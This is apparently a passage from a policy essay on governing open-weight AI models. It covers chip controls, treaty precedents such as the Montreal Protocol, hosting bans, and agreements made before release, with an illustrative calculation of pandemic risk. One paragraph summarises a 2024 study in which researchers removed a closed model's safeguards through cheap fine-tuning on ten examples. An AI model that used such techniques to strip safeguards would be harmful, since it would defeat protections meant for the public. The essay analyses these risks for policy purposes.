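Lewis reached a similar conclusion about biology in August 2026, after American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. The work prompted calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons. Lewis considers such an agreement unrealistic because the main powers would first have to share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that they needed to act on it. He found China and Russia unwilling to discuss the risks seriously. These political obstacles would exist even if nobody could copy a model. The American and Chinese governments have since started talks on AI, which weakens his case a little, but they have announced no limits.

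### Chips and the ageing of models

One reply is that most people still cannot run or fine-tune the largest published models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that doing so takes resources and expertise, so the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced attackers. If so, controls on chips and cloud services would limit misuse of these models even after publication.

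That protection may not last. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. She imagines a bomb needing less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains a little uranium. Chips also limit some kinds of misuse much more than others. Attacking thousands of companies at once takes a lot of computing, but getting instructions for a weapon and help correcting mistakes takes very little.

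Another reply is that old models matter less as defences improve. AI Frontiers, although sceptical of treaties, partly supports this. It argues that even a primitive atomic bomb gives its owner great power, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs. Toner calls the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which governments can use to repair software, screen DNA orders and prepare vaccines. Kapoor and Narayanan point to automated tools that for years have found software flaws faster than people can. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defence because defenders knew their own systems better and had the money to use them.

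Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make published models much better at hacking, and hospitals and power companies may be slow to change. Defending against disease also takes more than a better model, because someone has to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. A treaty that stopped the training of better models would also keep the published models from becoming outdated and leave defenders without stronger models to use against them.

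### Old refrigerators and published models

The Montreal Protocol is the most encouraging precedent for an agreement that leaves alone what already exists, since the ozone layer is recovering even though the treaty left in place the CFCs already in equipment and products. Published models, like those CFCs, are widely scattered and mostly beyond the reach of controls on new production, but the differences between them matter more than these similarities.

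| | CFCs in equipment and foam | Published models |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | They leak away over decades | Copies last as long as people keep them, and can multiply |
| Greatest possible harm | Limited, because each tonne can escape only once | No fixed limit, because a copy can do harm repeatedly |
| What owners can change | They can slow or speed up the leak | They can make the model more capable |
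| Why people stop using them | Equipment wears out | A better model appears |

Suppose a bank of 100 tonnes loses 4 per cent of what remains each year. After 20 years about 44 tonnes are left, and total emissions can never exceed 100 tonnes. A government can therefore calculate the worst case and decide whether to accept it. Nobody can do the same for a published model, because the total harm depends on how many people use it, how long they use it and what improvements are made to it.

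In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) applies the Montreal precedent to chips instead. He wants new AI chips to contain tamper-resistant parts that can prove how owners have used the chips. Older chips would keep running without these controls for years, as old refrigerators kept running on CFCs, but their share of the world's computing power would shrink. This comparison is closer because factories have to make chips and chips eventually wear out. But it weakens if the computing needed for a dangerous task keeps falling, because old chips would then become more useful to attackers every year, whereas the amount of CFCs in an old refrigerator doesn't grow.

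### Bans on use and on hosting

Governments can also ban an act when they cannot control the means. Most states with a chemical industry could make poison gas, yet very few governments have used it since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. McNamara thinks a treaty could similarly stigmatize especially dangerous uses of AI, but he expects the stigma to come under serious pressure because AI is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Stigma works best on governments, which have reputations and trading partners to lose. It did not stop Islamic State from using poison gas, and it would have little effect on an anonymous criminal.

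MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, focuses more on the companies that distribute models. He opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw those that fail a safety assessment. American law can reach the hosting sites and cloud companies that most users depend on. Banned models would still be available where stolen credit cards and illegal drugs are sold, but ordinary businesses would not look for them there. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. He replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though criminals still get them.

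MacCarthy's reply is convincing for harms that grow with the number of offenders. It is weaker for a model that could help start a pandemic, because the few people who would go looking for it in obscure places are the ones a government most needs to stop. He recognises that American law is hard to enforce against foreign hosts, so he wants China's cooperation.

### The case against restricting open models

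Some people would object to restrictions even if they could be enforced. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's federal district, argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative would push users to unofficial copies or to providers in countries with weaker rules, where the risk would be harder to see. He argues that it would also make poorer countries more dependent on a few foreign companies. He cites research that found only 30 countries with public cloud services offering AI chips, and estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters. A country without such chips can still download a small model and adapt it to its own language and laws.

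The evidence for dependence is stronger than the evidence that restrictions lead people to hide their use of AI. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in eight months. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69 per cent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But the survey concerned office rules on public AI services, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a law against a dangerous model. The smuggling is also a problem for Gomes's own plan, which depends on controlling chips.

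He also points out that closed models are less secure than they may appear. In a 2024 study, researchers weakened the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. They did the same to Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI could then change or close its service, but Meta could do nothing about existing copies of Llama 2.

Gomes accepts that licences and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme abilities. He also accepts that governments could abuse his chip controls to watch researchers or punish rivals, so he wants several parties to approve any order to slow or disable chips.

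The opposing camps are closer than they sometimes sound. By 3 August 2026, more than 270 organisations had signed the technology industry's letter against premature limits on open models, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had been accused of wanting a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he wrote that his company had never advocated one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Toner also rejects permanent non-proliferation but favours delays that give defenders time. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which abilities are dangerous enough to justify a delay, and how long that delay can last.

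### Two hypothetical models

Suppose two models have been published. The first helps criminals write convincing fraudulent messages, and 100,000 people each use it to steal an average of $1,000 a year. The second helps people make a dangerous pathogen, and 100 groups want to use it to do so. An agreement then removes both models from the main websites and cloud services, which stops 90 per cent of the misuse.

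For the pathogen model, the chance that at least one group succeeds in a year is:

chance of a pandemic = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* is each group's chance of success in a year and *n* is the number of groups. The table uses two values of *p*, one for skilled groups and one for groups that mostly fail at the laboratory work. All the figures are invented.

| | Fraud model | Pathogen model, *p* = 2% | Pathogen model, *p* = 0.01% |
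|---|---|---|---|
| One year without the agreement | $100 million stolen | 87% chance of a pandemic | 1% chance |
| One year with it | $10 million stolen | 18% chance | 0.1% chance |
| Ten years with it | $100 million stolen | 87% chance | 1% chance |

The agreement works well against fraud, even though the model has no bottleneck and thousands of copies survive. Against the pathogen model, the result depends on how hard the laboratory work is. If the groups are skilled, the agreement only postpones a probable disaster, which is worth doing if governments use the time to prepare. If they are mostly incompetent, it cuts a small risk by nine-tenths. Partial control can therefore be useful even when one copy can cause a catastrophe.

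The calculation makes two assumptions that favor the agreement. It treats the groups that keep access as typical, but the most capable and determined groups are probably the hardest to stop. It also assumes that the number of groups with access stays at ten. If they shared copies and the number doubled every year, more than 100 groups would have the model within four years.

If the developer had not yet published the pathogen model, and matching its abilities took 1,000 advanced chips, an agreement could keep the weights in a guarded data centre and prevent others from assembling that many chips, much as IAEA safeguards protect plutonium. How long this worked would depend on how quickly the required number of chips fell. If it fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite for training, 16 chips would be enough in just under four years. If it fell by 30 per cent a year, that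 would take almost 12 years.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of this fall. More people can reach a given level of ability, while the biggest spenders use the same savings to get further ahead. The biggest spenders will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, which gives governments some warning, provided the developer tells them and doesn't publish the model. Toner distinguishes limiting the most advanced models, which will probably keep needing huge clusters, from keeping a fixed ability scarce, which gets harder every year. Chip controls suit the first aim much better, so free copying is a more serious objection to a treaty meant to prevent terrorism than to one meant to prevent superintelligence.

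### Agreement before release

Some researchers conclude that governments should act before a dangerous model becomes public. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the space for restraint "narrows considerably" once developers have released a capability or militaries have adopted it. In April 2026 their institute brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. A second meeting is due in April 2027. Formal diplomacy has been slower, and negotiators at the 2026 NPT review conference removed every mention of AI from the draft.

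*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because publication is irreversible, every precaution taken beforehand matters more. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes closing only its most capable tier, so that hospitals, researchers and small companies could continue using less powerful open models. The commentary to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, goes further and rejects waiting for better evidence before shutting down AI research, because the situation may not become much clearer until it is too late.

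An early agreement also has drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan object that precautionary rules restrict companies and users who have harmed nobody, based on predictions that may be wrong. Keeping weights unpublished also does not guarantee their security. Hatz describes Toby Ord's study of the wartime atomic bomb project, which Soviet spies penetrated despite its strict secrecy. Ord concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind even a laboratory with that level of security.

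Governments would also have to agree on inspections quickly. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never settled the difference, and that year's treaty left underground tests out. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, expects a similar dispute over AI, because inspectors who check a data centre may also learn commercial and military secrets. Speed matters more for AI. Daley writes that inspections provide no warning if they discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.
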